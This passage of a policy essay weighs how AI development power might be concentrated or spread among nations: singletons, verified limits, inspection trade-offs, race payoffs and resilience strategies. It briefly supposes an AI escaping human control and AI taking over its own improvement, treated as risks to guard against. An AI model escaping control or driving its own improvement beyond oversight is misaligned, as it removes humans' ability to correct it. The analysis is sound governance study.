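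The best argument for concentrating power is that spreading it is dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon observes that if AI let individuals everywhere design and release deadly, highly infectious pathogens, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. When several projects offer similar capabilities, the least careful one determines how easily such people get help, whereas a singleton could refuse them. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. Hoffman adds that safety will probably require some complicated manoeuvres, which a project with a large and unique advantage has time for.

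Fearon does not call for a singleton. He hopes the United States and China will find a common interest in controlling dangerous biology, as Washington and Moscow did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects this to be harder because open access to the same science has enormous benefits and prohibited work is difficult to detect. But his worry is a reason to restrict who can use certain capabilities, which two or three governments could do together without one ruling the others. Katzke and Futerman's worry can't be addressed this way, because a singleton would leave no one outside it who could impose restrictions.

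The risk of an accident could favor having a single project instead. If five projects each have an independent 3% chance of losing control of an AI that nobody can stop, the chance that at least one does is about 14%, and a single careful project would be safer. But if the other four could contain the escaped AI, having several projects would make an accident less dangerous. Their ability to contain it probably depends on how far ahead it is, so projects at similar levels have a better chance than a leader's distant followers do.

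### Verified limits on everyone

A limit that applies to every project avoids two ways that targeted suppression backfires. It doesn't necessarily shrink the leader's advantage, and it doesn't put one group of managers under pressure to finish before the next attack. It can still lead projects to work in secret, because a project that breaks the rules while others obey them could take the lead.

Inspections could help catch cheating, but they have to reveal enough to build trust without exposing a country's secrets to its rivals. Katzke and Futerman take this trade-off between transparency and security from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have argued that the trade-off is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and when it is used throughout the economy.

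In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI has both features and that an "IAEA for AI" would fail. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's armed forces, but inspecting an advanced AI model could expose its algorithms, its training data and its owner's plans for it.

Katzke and Futerman apply the same theory and reach the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. They agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which would set it apart from ordinary civilian work, and that no economy depends on superintelligence yet. They acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Both have become more plausible since they wrote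 in December 2024, so Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism now looks better founded.

One way around the trade-off is to have an inspector see nearly everything but publish only conclusions. METR's assessment of Anthropic worked somewhat like this. Despite the company's redactions, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose whether they relied heavily on the redacted material. A competitor that trusts METR learns something useful without learning Anthropic's methods. But a Chinese official may see little reason to trust an American evaluator, and an international inspectorate would have to earn both sides' trust.

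Vaynman and Volpe prefer a more modest arrangement, which they call an AI cartel. Leading states and companies would agree to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware or adding verifiable watermarks. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts and valuable markets. The arrangement could reduce suspicion about weapons, but it would do little to prevent a singleton, because a civilian company could reach superintelligence without breaking the rules.

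National laws could go further but would cover fewer projects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses principles that Amodei has proposed for legislation, including evaluators inside each company with employee-like access and a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Such a law would treat all of a country's developers alike, but foreign projects could use the delay to catch up.

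### Removing the reason to race

Katzke and Futerman would rather persuade governments that racing is self-defeating. They argue that racers can gain the decisive military advantage they hope for only if progress is very sudden, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. But sudden progress leaves the least time to learn how to control the AI. A winner that avoids both war and loss of control still faces the concentration of power at home. If progress is gradual, coming first is not decisive and governments have much less reason to race.

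In one example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they don't, they see a 20% chance that China will, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They therefore race to build it. To change their minds, a treaty has to reduce the risk that China cheats and builds one to below 10%, but it need not eliminate that risk.

Under the paper's illustrative payoffs, holding back can also make sense when inspections are imperfect. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back as long as it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. But this threshold is sensitive to the value of winning, and would rise to 50% if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2.

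This approach avoids the backfire mechanisms because nobody attacks or obstructs anyone. Its weakness is enforcement. Katzke and Futerman expect the prospect of war to make informed, rational governments comply, with few further measures needed. But a government that is confident it can control its AI will value winning more, and a new leader may not share a predecessor's fears. Anyone who doubts that governments will stay rational for decades has reason to want a stronger guarantee, which again means a suppressor with the powers of a singleton.

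Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than verification technology, and recent diplomacy supports their view. In November 2025, Deccan Herald reported that the United States had rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (September 2026) presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth.

Britain wants to secure an AI safety agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its 2027 presidency of the G20. According to the British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would commit countries to human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. The outline contains no cap on capabilities and no penalties for breaking the rules, so a verified global limit is still a long way off. Business Quarter's *Britain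 prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting the agreement ahead of a domestic AI law. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, predicts that American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable will make consensus very difficult.

### Surviving a rival's lead

Countries that can't agree on limits could try to ensure a rival's success doesn't leave them helpless. If enough of them managed it, no project could form a singleton, and nobody would need the power to stop every leading project.

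Mazarr proposes a strategy of this kind, called Resilient Equilibrium, as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather as much intelligence as possible about each other's progress, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part is resilience: spare capacity, better cybersecurity, protection for power grids and other vital services, and a population trained to cope with disruption. Mazarr wants to recreate what he sees as the real source of peace in the Cold War, which was that neither side could gain by striking first because the other could still retaliate.

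A believable promise not to attack would remove the fear that leads managers to rush or hide. However, Mazarr admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He also recommends that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, but if China did the same, American intelligence would find it harder to follow Chinese progress. Because both sides keep investing, a close race would still pressure them to cut safety work.

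RAND's "Rideout" strategy relies even less on agreement. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course the technology took. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. Because it doesn't depend on holding anybody back, it gives a foreign project little reason to hide or to rush before an attack.

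Protection is expensive, though. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a country pays most of the cost in advance and gets little for it if an attacker can find a remaining weak point. Private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. But RAND has suggested that as damaging AI incidents become more common, resilience could give a firm or a country an advantage over its competitors.

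Fearon offers the best reason to think that a country could withstand a rival's lead in AI. He argues that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable against a country that deploys its nuclear forces well. The attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher and could never rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. If he is right, even a country with a huge lead in AI and industry couldn't safely conquer a nuclear power. Shulman and Armstrong expected the opposite, because an intelligence explosion might put the leader many generations of technology ahead, but neither side can test its view in advance.

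Nuclear weapons also give only limited protection against a singleton. Countries without them, or without an ally that has them, would remain exposed. A threat to destroy cities may not deter an AI that has escaped human control. Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so they might attack if they wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise their missiles.

Both resilience strategies need time. Mueller wrote in 2025 that he didn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and that economies and armed forces would then take more than a few years to absorb it. On that schedule, a government could see a new weapon coming and prepare a response. If AI research keeps accelerating, as METR found it was at Anthropic, the leader may have its next weapon before the others have finished defending against the previous one.
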